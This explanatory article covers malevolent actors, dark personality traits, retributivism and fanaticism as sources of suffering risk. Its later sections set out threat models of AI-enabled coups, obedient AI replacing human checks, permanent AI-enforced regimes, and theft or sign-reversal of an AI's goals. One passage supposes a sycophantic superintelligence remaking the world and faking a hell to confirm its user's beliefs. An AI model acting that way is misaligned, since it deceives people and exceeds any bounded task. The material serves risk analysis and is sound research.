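# Malevolent actors and sadistic or punitive values as a source of suffering risk

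## What malevolent actors and suffering risks are

In writing about the long-term future, malevolent actors are people who place negative value, or none, on the well-being of others, and who hold power or might come to hold it. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far greater scale than any that has existed so far. Some researchers argue that some of the worst possible futures would come about because a malevolent person or group gained control of very advanced artificial intelligence and used it to make others suffer, or let them suffer without caring. The argument draws on personality psychology, the history of dictatorship and theoretical work on AI, and its present form dates from 2020.

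### Suffering risks and the sources of suffering

David Althaus, a researcher who co-wrote the main texts on malevolent actors, points out in an online discussion that an s-risk by definition involves vastly more suffering than now exists on Earth, so even the suffering of all wild animals alive today does not qualify. Wild animal suffering would become an s-risk only if someone spread it to other star systems and refused every attempt to relieve it.

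Suffering is usually classed as agential, incidental or natural harm. Agential harm is intended, as when a torturer wants the victim's pain. Incidental harm is a by-product of some other aim. For example, a regime that exploited digital minds (conscious software, if such a thing is possible) as cheap labor might cause extreme suffering while caring only about output. Natural harm, such as hunger and disease among wild animals, occurs without anyone pursuing an aim.

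Most suffering today belongs to the last two kinds, so a focus on cruel people needs a defense. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), co-written by Althaus and Clare Harris, offers one. As technology improves, people become able to remove the harms they do not want, and deaths from infection and starvation have already fallen a great deal since 1800. If that trend continues far enough, the remaining suffering will mostly be what somebody powerful wants. Althaus adds that someone who loves wild nature, but not the animals' pain, might accept an arrangement that kept the ecosystem and removed the pain, while someone who wants the pain itself has no reason to accept.

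Factory farming is an awkward case for this reasoning. Modern technology made it possible, and it kills hundreds of billions of animals a year by the fanaticism essay's count, yet hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. Suffering that is a by-product disappears only if the people in charge care enough to pay for removing it, and so far they mostly have not. This is one reason the definition of malevolence has to include indifference as well as cruelty.

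### Malevolence and the dark traits

*What is malevolence?* (Althaus et al., 2024) defines malevolence as a disposition to place no value, or negative value, on the well-being of others. Most people give a stranger's welfare a small but positive weight. An indifferent person gives it zero weight and will hurt the stranger whenever that is useful. A cruel person gives it a negative weight and would spend time or money to make the stranger worse off. Both are malevolent under this definition, but only the cruel person has a reason to create suffering that serves no further purpose.

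Psychologists have mostly studied malevolence in terms of lasting personality traits. Four traits dominate the discussion: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Together they are called the dark tetrad, and the older term "dark triad" covers the first three. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) bases its argument on the tetrad and uses "malevolent" only for people who clearly show at least some of these traits at a highly elevated level.

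| Trait | Core features | Everyday example | Extreme example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends; indifference to morality; a strong drive for power or wealth | Flattering a superior | Killing former friends to consolidate power |
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance; entitlement; a craving for admiration | Lying about one's achievements to win approval | A dictator who pours a country's resources into a cult of his own person |
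| Psychopathy | Callousness and lack of guilt, often together with recklessness and antisocial behavior | A manager who impresses the boss and treats subordinates badly | Killing without remorse |
| Sadism | Pleasure in causing or watching the suffering of others | Enjoying a political opponent's minor mishap | Enjoying the sight of a person under torture |

The extreme column has historical counterparts. After the attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler ordered the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann cite this as a sign of personal sadism, beyond the mass killing that Hitler directed from a distance. The account is Speer's recollection alone, and much of what we know about dictators' private pleasures comes from similar members of their inner circles.

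The clinical concept of psychopathy fits this subject badly. The standard instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, has 20 items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt. The other covers impulsiveness, reactive anger and the absence of realistic goals. People who score high on both often end up in prison, where researchers can easily study them. Althaus and Baumann worry more about people who score high on the first group and low on the second. Such people are callous, but patient and self-controlled enough to build a career. They have no reason to see a therapist and may never be convicted of a crime, so the clinical literature contains little about them.

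Narcissism also takes several forms. Grandiose narcissists tend to be outgoing and dominant and often make a charming first impression, while vulnerable narcissists are touchy, envious and low in self-esteem. Psychiatrists have proposed a third type, malignant narcissism, which combines narcissistic personality disorder with antisocial behavior, a paranoid outlook and sadism that the person sees nothing wrong with. Several writers have applied that label to dictators.

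Spite is related to sadism but is not part of the tetrad. It means accepting a loss to oneself in order to harm others. It differs from sadism in requiring this loss but not pleasure in the harm. The harm to others can be a physical injury or something like a lost bonus. Vengefulness, the disposition to return harm for a perceived wrong, overlaps with both spite and sadism. It is related to retributivism, the philosophical view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself because they deserve it, though people of quite gentle temperament can hold this view.

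People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all of the traits express a single general disposition, which they called the dark factor of personality, or D. It is modelled on g, the general factor that intelligence researchers infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They describe people high in D as ruthlessly pursuing their own interests, accepting or even seeking harm to others along the way, and holding beliefs that justify doing so. Researchers dispute whether D is a real cause or a statistical summary. Either way, a D score has a practical drawback for assessing suffering risks, because a greedy and entitled person can have the same score as someone with a taste for cruelty, who would put an all-powerful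 AI to worse use.

Dark traits are matters of degree, and the lines that separate a "psychopath" or a "narcissist" from everyone else are largely conventions. *What is malevolence?* describes two estimates of how common narcissistic personality disorder was in the same sample of 43,093 American adults. One research team counted anyone with at least five of nine symptoms, provided that at least one symptom caused trouble at work or in social life, and found a rate of 6.2 percent. A later team used a stricter rule, counting only symptoms that caused distress or impairment, and found a rate of 1.0 percent.

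Thinking of malevolence as all or nothing also leads to bad inferences about individuals, such as that someone with sincere ideals can't be malevolent. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for the communist cause before he had any power. Hitler was a vegetarian on moral grounds and described slaughterhouses at dinner to put his colleagues off eating meat. Nearly everyone also has some malevolence in the broad sense, since hardly anyone cares about strangers as much as about themselves. Althaus and his co-authors therefore recommend thinking in probabilities. An observer can estimate a 30 percent chance that a colleague has strongly elevated dark traits, and take precautions, without making a final judgment about that colleague's character.

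### Where the idea came from

Althaus and Tobias Baumann published their essay on April 29, 2020, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. They added to the ancient worry about tyrants by linking the psychology of dark traits to the far future. They started from Hitler, Mao and Stalin, and asked the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with immortality technology and an obedient artificial intelligence of human level or above. The result could be lock-in, a state in which values or rulers can no longer be changed, with nobody left to restrain the ruler's sadism. They also listed more ordinary routes to harm, such as war, arms races, corruption and the decay of public institutions, but conceded that the evidence tying these to malevolent leaders was "fairly weak."

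By 2022 the EA Forum's encyclopedia had an entry on the essay's subject, *Risks from malevolent actors*, which classes malevolence as a risk factor, something that makes many different catastrophes more likely, rather than as a separate kind of catastrophe. By then 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, had listed the subject as a potential top priority.

*What is malevolence?* followed on October 23, 2024. One of its authors had begun the project in late 2020 and set it aside. Althaus resumed it in 2023, partly because recent events seemed to show again how much influence malevolent people can have. Some of the authors also had a personal motive, having dealt with highly narcissistic and Machiavellian people in the effective altruism movement. The essay is meant as a starting point, and its authors warn that they may not have carefully checked every study they cite.

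The third main text, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026), focuses more on belief than temperament. It defines ideological fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means. It develops at length an idea from Althaus's earlier short note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, where he suggested that fanatics might be even more worrying than sadists, since they may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers.

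Althaus wrote or co-wrote all of these texts, and they all appeared on the same forum, so their agreement is only weak evidence. Any other support has to come from the psychologists, historians and computer scientists whose work the argument draws on, most of whom were studying something else.

### The argument as a chain

Three technical terms come up often. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person directing it wants. Much AI safety research aims for this because a powerful system pursuing its own goals could be disastrous, but an intent-aligned AI would also try to carry out a malevolent person's orders. The fanaticism essay notes that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia." Brain emulation is a hypothetical working copy of a human brain run on a computer.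 It matters here chiefly because a ruler who existed as software would not have to die, whereas the rule of both Stalin and Mao ended only with their deaths.

The case rests on six claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. Claims 1 to 4 concern whether there is a danger, and claims 5 and 6 concern whether working on it is a good use of time.

1. Some people want others to suffer, or do not care whether they do. Surveys can show how many people will admit to this, and laboratory experiments can show whether they act on it when acting costs them something. Answers on a questionnaire are cheap, and no ethics board would allow an experiment with high stakes, so both methods leave a gap between what they measure and what a dictator does.

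2. Such people gain power more often than others. The evidence here consists of studies that compare leaders with the general population or follow careers over time. The argument can survive without this claim. *What is malevolence?* makes the point that if the people in control of transformative AI were only as malevolent as the average citizen, there would still be a real chance that one of them behaved malevolently. Overrepresentation would make a bad situation worse.

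3. The motives of rulers change what happens. Only history can test this, and it is a poor laboratory. The great atrocities had many causes, among them economic collapse and extremist ideology. Althaus and Baumann themselves raise a further difficulty: biographers may look harder for cruelty in a leader who did great harm, and overlook the same traits in one who did good. Leaders who took over similar regimes and governed them very differently, as Gorbachev and Stalin did, offer some leverage.

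4. Advanced AI would multiply the harm that one such ruler could do. Nobody can observe this in advance. The support is theoretical, an account of what has limited tyrants so far and which of those limits AI would lift, with some help from tests of whether present AI systems refuse cruel instructions.

5. Few people work on the problem. This is a question of counting researchers, projects and money, and of deciding whether work on neighboring problems, such as the defense of democracy, should count too.

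6. Something can be done. The proposal that gets most attention is to screen candidates for powerful positions, which would require a manipulation-proof measure, that is, a test of malevolence that an intelligent person with a motive to cheat cannot easily game. Trials can establish how often a given test catches the people it should and how often it accuses the wrong ones. They cannot settle whether voters, parties or companies would agree to use it.

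## Why someone would want others to suffer

The people who matter most here want the suffering itself, or want something they can get only through it. Someone who hurts people for profit, by contrast, has no reason to continue once the profit ends. Sadism, spite, revenge, retributive belief and fanatical hatred all fit this description to varying degrees. The differences between these motives would matter a great deal in a person with enormous power. Someone who has to watch the suffering can attend to only so much of it. If the wish can be satisfied, the harm stops when it is. Other people have a chance to prevent the harm if careful reflection would dissolve the wish, or if the person would give it up in exchange for something else.

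Several of the answers below follow from how psychologists and philosophers define the motives, because hardly anyone has studied these questions directly.

| Motive | Does the agent want suffering for itself? | Must the agent witness it? | Can the wish be satisfied? | Would it survive reflection? | Would the agent trade it away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | As a source of pleasure | Usually, or at least believe in it | Unknown | In some people | Often, for other pleasures |
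| Spite | Wants harm, which may not involve suffering | No | Yes, once the cost gets too high | Doubtful | Yes, if the price is right |
| Revenge | Yes, for a particular target | Often wants to know of it | Usually | Often not | Often, for compensation |
| Retributive belief | In some versions of the theory | No | Yes, when the guilty have had their due | Yes, in many careful people | Sometimes, since other goods can outweigh it |
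| Fanatical hatred | Sometimes; many fanatics only want the enemy gone | No | Perhaps never | Probably, if the fanatic rejects reflection itself | Rarely |

### Sadism, spite and revenge

Strictly speaking, a sadist wants the pleasure that comes from a victim's pain, so a drug with the same effect might be a substitute. But *What is malevolence?* cites experimental evidence that sadistic people care whether the victim really suffers, and that neither aggression alone nor the appearance of pain is enough for them. Faked pain might still satisfy a sadist who believed it was real.

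The need to witness suffering limits how many victims a sadist wants more than how severely the sadist wants each one to suffer. A sadist with a million victims would never see most of them, and would gain little from their suffering unless just knowing about it were also enjoyable. It is unclear whether the desire to see suffering can be satisfied. Baumeister and Campbell suggested in 1999 that sadistic behavior might be addictive, but nobody appears to have tested the idea directly.

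Spite means harming others at a loss to oneself, which limits how much harm a spiteful agent will do. The agent stops when the loss outweighs the value it places on the harm. Wealth weakens this limit because the same loss matters less to a very rich agent. An outsider can often persuade the agent to refrain by offering something it values more than the harm. A victim who makes the offer has a harder time, since the spiteful agent dislikes any deal that leaves the victim better off.

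People seek revenge for a real or imagined wrong, so they have a particular target and usually some idea of how much harm would be enough. People in laboratory experiments give up money to take revenge, but people also accept money to forgo it. Under Anglo-Saxon law, a killer's family could end a feud by paying a set price, the wergild. However, avengers are bad judges of how much harm is enough. Lawgivers introduced the rule of "an eye for an eye" to stop victims from taking more than they had lost.

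Evidence is mixed on whether people who want others to suffer would still want this after careful reflection. *What is malevolence?* describes a 2023 study by Sharpe and colleagues that asked people how much they liked various dark traits. Those who scored high on the traits disliked them less than others did, but still rated them below the midpoint of the scale. Malignant narcissists, by contrast, are at ease with their sadism. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus writes that some people with malevolent urges would change them if they could, though he leaves open how many. Others, he writes, endorse their urges and regard empathy as weakness.

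### Retributivism as a theory of punishment

Unlike these motives, retributive belief is a considered moral view with able defenders. It begins from an intuition that most people share, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) isolates with a hypothetical case. A court has convicted a man of rape, and an illness has since left him unable to attack anyone. The judge could secretly send him to live in comfort on a tropical island if he regularly poses for films in prison clothes. The public would believe he was suffering, and the films would deter others as well as a real sentence would. Many people feel that this arrangement would be unjust, even though a real punishment would do no further good.

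Retributivism consists of three claims. First, people who culpably commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer punishment in proportion to the wrong. Second, it is right, or good in itself, for a legitimate punisher to impose that punishment, whether or not doing so brings any other benefit. Third, nobody may punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than their wrong warrants. The ban on excess is as much a part of retributivism as the demand for punishment. It forbids a judge to make a terrible example of a shoplifter, even if deterring enough people might give a judge who cares only about consequences a reason to do so.

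Michael Moore, the best-known modern defender of retributivism, holds that it is intrinsically good for the guilty to receive their just deserts, and that society has a duty to see that they do. He writes that retributivists are not "monomaniacal," and that the costs of punishing, or other goods such as constitutional liberties, can outweigh this duty. Moore defends the underlying intuition by imagining himself as the offender. If he had committed some horrible crime, he hopes he would "feel guilty unto death" and would welcome punishment, and he thinks it condescending to hold other people to a lower standard. Critics answer that a person may demand things of himself that others have no right to impose on him.

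Most of the hostility to retributivism concerns the idea that suffering can be good. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called it "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" that turns two evils, wickedness and pain, into a good. Other critics deny that people have the kind of free will that desert requires, or doubt that courts can know how culpable anyone is. Many present-day retributivists no longer claim that suffering is good. Some of them think wrongdoers deserve to lose their liberty or to feel guilt. Antony Duff sees punishment as a way to communicate censure and lead the offender to repent. Only retributivists who think deserved suffering is good in itself have a reason to want it, and the argument about suffering risks applies only to them.

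Even retributivists like Moore are far from cruel. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution involves either no particular emotion or pleasure at justice being done. A retributivist does not need to watch the punishment and does not want there to be more wrongdoers, whereas a sadist is always glad of another victim. Given unlimited power, someone with Moore's views would presumably do no more than run strict courts.

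### Sentences longer than a life

The rule of proportion limits punishment only if the limits themselves stay fixed. In *Enhanced punishment* (2013), Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered how improving technology might change them. She started from the murder of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old English boy whose mother and stepfather had starved and beaten him. Each received a life sentence with a minimum of thirty years, which seemed to Roache "almost laughably inadequate" compared with what they had done. She assumed, as British law does, that retributive punishment was appropriate, and asked how technology might make it more severe without making it inhumane.

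Drugs that stop aging could turn a life sentence into one of several hundred years. Prison designers could use research on the perception of time to make a sentence pass as slowly as possible. Robot guards would remove one reason to keep prisoners content, the safety of human staff. The most extreme possibility is to copy a prisoner's mind onto a computer and run it a million times faster than a brain, so the prisoner would experience a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours. Roache doubted this would ever be practical, because nobody knows whether the process would move the person into the computer, make a copy, or kill them.

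Philosophers who commented on the post found the proposals either too weak or too cruel. Owen Schaefer observed that most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so extra centuries might be a favor to them, and making those centuries bad enough to be a real punishment would be torture. David Wallace objected that whips, racks and starvation diets already exist and cost little, but Britain does not use them, on the principle that the state must never inflict that much suffering on anyone, whatever they did to their victims. The new methods are therefore useless to people who accept this principle and unnecessary for everyone else, who could use the existing ones. Roache replied that she opposed torture, and that it might be possible to make the most severe sentences more unpleasant before they became inhumane.

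Luke Davies (2014), in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that there is little such room. If a drug sped up a prisoner's thoughts, the prisoner would be trapped with them for what felt like a very long time. Davies called this psychological torture and wanted it prohibited. Anders Sandberg, who was working with Roache on a paper about the subject, doubted that very long sentences would make life unbearable, since people adapt to most things. He also thought that life extension would trouble retributivists even if nobody developed it as a punishment. Some prisoners now have sentences far longer than a human life and die before serving most of the term. If life extension kept them alive to serve it all, judges would have to revise the sentences to keep them proportionate.

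The episode drew a lot of anger. In an exchange that Gizmodo reprinted, an interviewer had asked whether it would be unethical to make someone who had tortured and murdered a child experience a 1,000-year sentence, and many readers thought Roache was in favor. In March 2014 she added a note to her post saying that she did not advocate these punishments. The next month, in an interview reproduced in *More cyborg justice* (Roache, 2014), a blogger told her that almost everyone still read her as supporting harsh punishment. The New Atlantis quoted her defense, "There's a difference between considering the ethics of an idea and endorsing it," and treated it as an evasion.

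Her critics had misread her, but the thought experiment is still worrying. In a few paragraphs, it reaches a thousand years of hard labor for one dreadful crime, without any fanaticism or sadism. If the victim's suffering determines how much punishment is permitted, worse crimes permit harsher punishments. Until now, death has limited even the longest sentences to a human lifespan. Without that limit, a society would depend on Wallace's separate rule against torturing anyone at all to prevent extreme punishments.

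### How fanaticism removes the limits

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanaticism as a triad. The first part is dogmatic certainty. The fanatic treats a holy book, a party or a leader as infallible and regards doubt as wicked. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that "the Führer is always right," and the Khmer Rouge taught that their organization could not make mistakes.

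The second part is Manichean tribalism, which divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them." The group regarded as evil tends to expand. Stalin had Trotskyists executed, although they were also communists, and the Islamic State (ISIS) murdered other Muslims it considered insufficiently pious.

The third part is a readiness to use any means. To people who believe victory will bring paradise, almost anything seems justified, and compassion for the enemy starts to look like weakness. ISIS fighters burned captives alive and proudly distributed films of it.

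Fanaticism is so dangerous because it combines certainty, hatred and a willingness to use violence. What the essay calls a "Bayesian Nazi" would lack the certainty, holding Nazi views but revising them as evidence came in. Someone who is certain but not hateful has no motive for mass harm, and someone who is hateful but will not use violence does little damage. People can also hold strong convictions without being fanatics. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

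Fanaticism can remove the limits of retributivism one by one. An ordinary retributivist punishes culpable acts and excuses small children, people who made an honest mistake and people who acted under threat. A fanatic who divides humanity into two camps treats belonging to the wrong one as sufficient grounds for punishment. The guilty may then be a class, a people, or everyone who rejects the creed, rather than the few who have committed serious crimes.

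Courts can seldom be sure how blameworthy a person is, which gives them a reason to be cautious and to hear appeals. Fanatics have no such doubts, so they also lack this safeguard.

People who see an enemy as irredeemable may see no point at which punishment should end. A proportionate sentence ends because the wrong was finite and the offender has been punished enough for it. But if they believe the enemy is wicked by nature, no amount of punishment will seem enough. A fanatic can even call endless pain proportionate if he believes that unbelief is an infinite offense, or that traitors have deprived humanity of salvation.

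The remaining limits on punishment are the rule against torture, the question of who has the authority to punish, and Moore's willingness to weigh punishment against other goods. Someone ready to use any means would ignore all three. The essay also describes purity spirals, in which members of a movement compete to prove their zeal, as they did in the French Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. In such a contest, a person who proposed merely executing the enemy could look like a traitor, and the definition of "enemy" could keep widening so that there was always someone left to punish.

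Most fanatics in history seem to have wanted to eliminate their enemies rather than keep them alive in pain. The Nazis, for example, set out to exterminate the Jews. The essay's finding that fanatics caused most deaths from mass violence since 1800 is therefore weak evidence of how many of them valued suffering. Torture under such regimes also served practical ends, such as extracting confessions and frightening the population. The essay concedes this but argues that the torture often went beyond what those ends required. That is plausible for the worst camps and prisons, though it is hard to distinguish a desire for retribution from the ordinary brutality of unrestrained guards.

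### Doctrines of hell

Religious teaching about hell describes punishment without end. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked," and that God lets them see the sufferings of the damned so that they may enjoy their happiness more and thank him for it. Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American preacher, wrote, "The sight of hell torments will exalt the happiness of the saints forever." The Quran (4:56) warns that when the skin of those who reject God's verses has burned away, God will replace it so that they continue to taste the punishment. According to two sayings of Muhammad in a collection that Sunni Muslims regard as highly authoritative, a hundred people, or even a thousand, will go to hell for each one who enters paradise.

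Whether any of this expresses cruelty depends on what the blessed enjoy. By Nozick's distinction, their joy is retributive if they enjoy God's justice, but sadistic if they enjoy the pain itself. Aquinas mentions gratitude, which is neither retributive nor sadistic.

These doctrines also contain a strong safeguard. Christianity and Islam teach that God alone made hell and that judgment belongs to him. A person who set up a hell would be usurping God's place, and most believers would immediately recognize this as blasphemy. Devout believers in hell also have less reason to create one, because they believe God already has. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* states that no serious theologian is known to have ever proposed doing so. Many Christians hold that God will eventually redeem everyone, or that the unredeemed cease to exist, and Sufi Muslims have long put mercy before retribution.

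The essay offers several conjectures about why someone might build a hell. One is that a fanatic might want to make scripture come true. ISIS committed fighters to holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. Someone with the same attitude and much better technology might regard building a physical heaven and hell as an act of faith. But the fighters at Dabiq expected God to bring about the supernatural events, and trying to do that themselves would have been a far larger step.

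Another conjecture involves sycophantic AI, which tells its users what they want to hear. A superintelligent system that carried this to extremes might rearrange the world to confirm its user's beliefs. It could build the paradise and hell that the user expected and pass them off as God's work. However, it might not need real victims, since convincing images of the damned would confirm the user's beliefs just as well.

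The remaining possibilities are harder to assess because they are open-ended. A powerful person might adopt a private reading of scripture, perhaps as a cover for sadism, or brain emulation might give rise to new religions with their own ideas about the afterlife. People can also wish for a hell without being religious. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for his compassionate view of human behavior, opens the book *Behave* with his own fantasy of making Hitler suffer as if in the fires of hell. A secular regime could inflict similar suffering on traitors or counterrevolutionaries. These routes are all speculative, but they are worth considering because a minority of people in surveys agree that if hell did not exist, we should create it.

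### Reflection and moral trade

One hopeful view is that few people want suffering for its own sake, and that fewer still would want it after careful thought. Several proposals for handling advanced AI rely on a similar assumption. One is a "long reflection," in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. Another is to have AI systems act on what their users would want if those users knew more, thought longer and were "more the people they wished they were."

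People differ in what they wish they were. A fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical leader of a theocratic state who obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040 after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. His record suggests that he would rather have the world changed to fit his faith, and an AI devoted to his wishes might change it for him.

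This argument applies best to fanatics who deny that evidence should change their minds. It applies less well to the many whose hatred rests on factual mistakes, such as the belief that a secret conspiracy is to blame for their country's troubles. Their hatred would lose its basis if they knew more, and according to the essay, many fanatics are capable of reform. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the procedure includes facts that a person would refuse to accept. Reflection also cannot be relied on to remove retributive beliefs, since philosophers such as Moore have examined them for decades and kept them.

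If reflection doesn't remove someone's wish for others to suffer, a bargain might keep them from acting on it. In a moral trade, parties with different values each give up what matters less to them. For example, if a company trains AI systems by a method that makes them suffer, but cares only about output, altruists can pay it to use a slightly less efficient method, and both sides gain. Similarly, if a sadist would give a tenth of his fortune to see someone in pain, a trade is possible as long as others would pay more than that to prevent it. If such wishes are rare and altruists control a sizable share of the world's resources, they could afford to buy off many of the people who have them.

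Althaus expects such trades to be much harder with people who put positive value on suffering than with people who are merely selfish. Fanatics also hold what psychologists call sacred values, which they refuse to weigh against anything else. Someone who regards punishing the wicked as a sacred duty would take an offer of money as an insult, and studies of political conflicts suggest that such material offers can backfire. Some values are also easier to combine than others. People who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could share a society that was both blissful and wise, but no arrangement could satisfy both the Nazis and the people they wanted to eliminate.

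Still, fanatics do make deals. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years, and imperial Japan surrendered after the second atomic bomb, though its ideology treated surrender as unthinkable. But Hitler broke his agreement with Stalin as soon as he thought he could win without it, so a bargain with a fanatic may last only while somebody has the strength to enforce it. Payment is also risky, because if altruists are known to pay people not to torture, that gives even people who would never have wanted torture for its own sake a reason to threaten it.

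## How advanced AI could increase the harm one cruel ruler can do

Anyone who has wanted to make a whole population suffer has needed many helpers. Stalin depended on guards, informers, clerks and generals, any of whom might refuse an order or turn on him. Foreign rivals also limited his power, and his death in 1953 ended it. Researchers who worry about malevolent actors think advanced AI could remove each of these limits.

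### Soldiers and officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how rulers depend on other people in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out policy and workers produce the wealth that pays for both, so even a dictator needs many people to be at least minimally willing to cooperate. If a government replaces soldiers with robots and officials with software, all trained to obey the head of state, each replacement reduces the number of people whose consent the ruler needs, until he can do without even his closest allies.

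Advanced AI could also make it harder for ordinary citizens to restrain a cruel ruler. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson describes a military regime in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. The officers could not run the country without everyone else, but with enough capable AI they could have replaced the people who refused to cooperate.

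Refusal has been a weaker check on cruelty than this account suggests, since Hitler and Stalin found enough people to run their camps. It may have mattered more in emergencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control over nuclear weapons with preventing a worldwide nuclear war, and questions whether military AI would allow the same kind of disobedience.

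The greatest change for a malevolent ruler might be that he no longer has to justify his aims to supporters. Davidson points out on AXRP that people who seize power today need an ideology or a justification that supporters can rally behind. A private desire to torture people cannot serve as one, but a ruler with an obedient AI workforce could act on that desire even if no political movement would adopt it.

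AI may not be this obedient. Forethought expects strong pressure to make government AI follow the law as well as orders. Its main worries are that governments will rush in wartime or that leaders will override this pressure. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), AI increases what a state can do but also makes its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A dictator who had dismissed his generals might still depend on his software supplier, at least until the software could maintain itself.

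### Surveillance and revolt

The number of officers in a secret police force limits how many people it can follow. AI could read every message and pick out the people most likely to organize a protest, so that the police could arrest them before they met. Forethought adds that governments already hold legal powers that they seldom use in full because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader use all of these powers, and only against opponents.

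AI would add little to the security of the very worst regimes, because internal protest has not brought them down anyway. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that foreign armies ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes, and that North Korea's has lasted since 1948. Milder dictatorships would gain more, because popular movements have toppled many of them. AI could make such dictatorships as secure as the worst regimes.

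Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that the population of a future dictatorship would probably support its leader sincerely, because its members would have been designed to. A ruler with such subjects would have no political reason to monitor or terrorize them, so if he still tortured people, it would be because he wanted to.

### Victims who exist as software

A tyrant can only harm the people and animals within reach. If software can suffer, that limit disappears, since anyone with enough computers can copy a program in moments. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of AI workers, if they used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. The estimate doesn't depend on whether these workers would feel anything, so the same calculation applies to ones that would.

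Running copied minds faster would further increase how much they could experience. In Roache's thought experiment, a copied mind runs a million times faster than a brain, so it would live through a million years in each calendar year. About 8,000 such minds would together experience 8 billion years in one calendar year, roughly as much as everyone now alive.

Nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer, and if they can't, this mechanism fails. It would also matter less to a sadist who needs to watch his victims than to someone who wants every unbeliever to suffer.

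### Rule without end

Stalin's successors began to release prisoners from the Gulag within weeks of his death. Drugs that stopped aging, or brain emulation, would rule out relief that depends on a ruler's death. In an essay, Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and putting a copy into every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. It argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. That may underestimate the conflict among the copies. Stalin had many of his old comrades shot, and every copy would share his ambition and know how ruthless the others were.

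A cruel system could also outlive its founder by a less exotic method. In the same essay, Forethought describes a dominant power that trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, gives it authority over all police and military robots, and stores copies of it in several places. The working AIs would change as they learned, so the system would regularly reload the stored original to check that their goals had stayed the same. It would be as if Americans could consult Madison and Hamilton whenever they disagreed about the US Constitution. A constitution that required punishing a hated group would be just as durable.

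### Rescue from outside

If nobody inside a country can stop its ruler, other countries still might, but technology that favors the defender would make this harder. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, by the estimate in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, but it deters far richer states because it can threaten them with enormous damage. Space settlement could make such protection permanent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a possible future in which star systems are so easy to defend that their original owners can keep them forever.

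States able to intervene might still choose not to. The fanaticism essay mentions respect for national sovereignty, the fear of seeming intolerant, and doubts about whether digital victims feel anything as possible reasons. The United States, for example, entered the Second World War only after Japan attacked it.

It is unclear whether future weapons will favor defense. On Forethought's podcast in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed whether a country that dominated space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it. Strong defenses would make a permanent enclave of cruelty more likely, but they would also stop a cruel ruler from conquering his neighbors, which makes a cruel world government less likely.

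### Obedient AI with a cruel owner

Intent alignment does not require that the user's aim be good. If the user is a sadist, an AI's accurate model of his intentions will include his wish for real victims rather than actors. Progress on intent alignment would make such an AI more dangerous because it would carry out his wishes more reliably.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* discusses two alternatives. An AI could follow what its user would want after reflection, but some cruel people would still want the same things. Developers could instead train it on principles that do not depend on any user's wishes. This seems safer if reasonable people choose the principles, but someone else who controlled the training could take them from *Mein Kampf*.

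A cruel person could gain control of an advanced AI without inventing it. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists several ways this could happen. A malevolent group could run its own laboratory, perhaps using material it stole from the leading developer or bought from a thief. A malevolent individual could hold a decisive job at the leading laboratory or in a government with power over it. An outsider could break in and corrupt the system. In one variant, an attacker takes an AI that values everyone's welfare and reverses the sign of its goal, so that it tries to make everyone as badly off as possible. This would work only on an AI with a goal that simple and broad, and such an AI may never exist.

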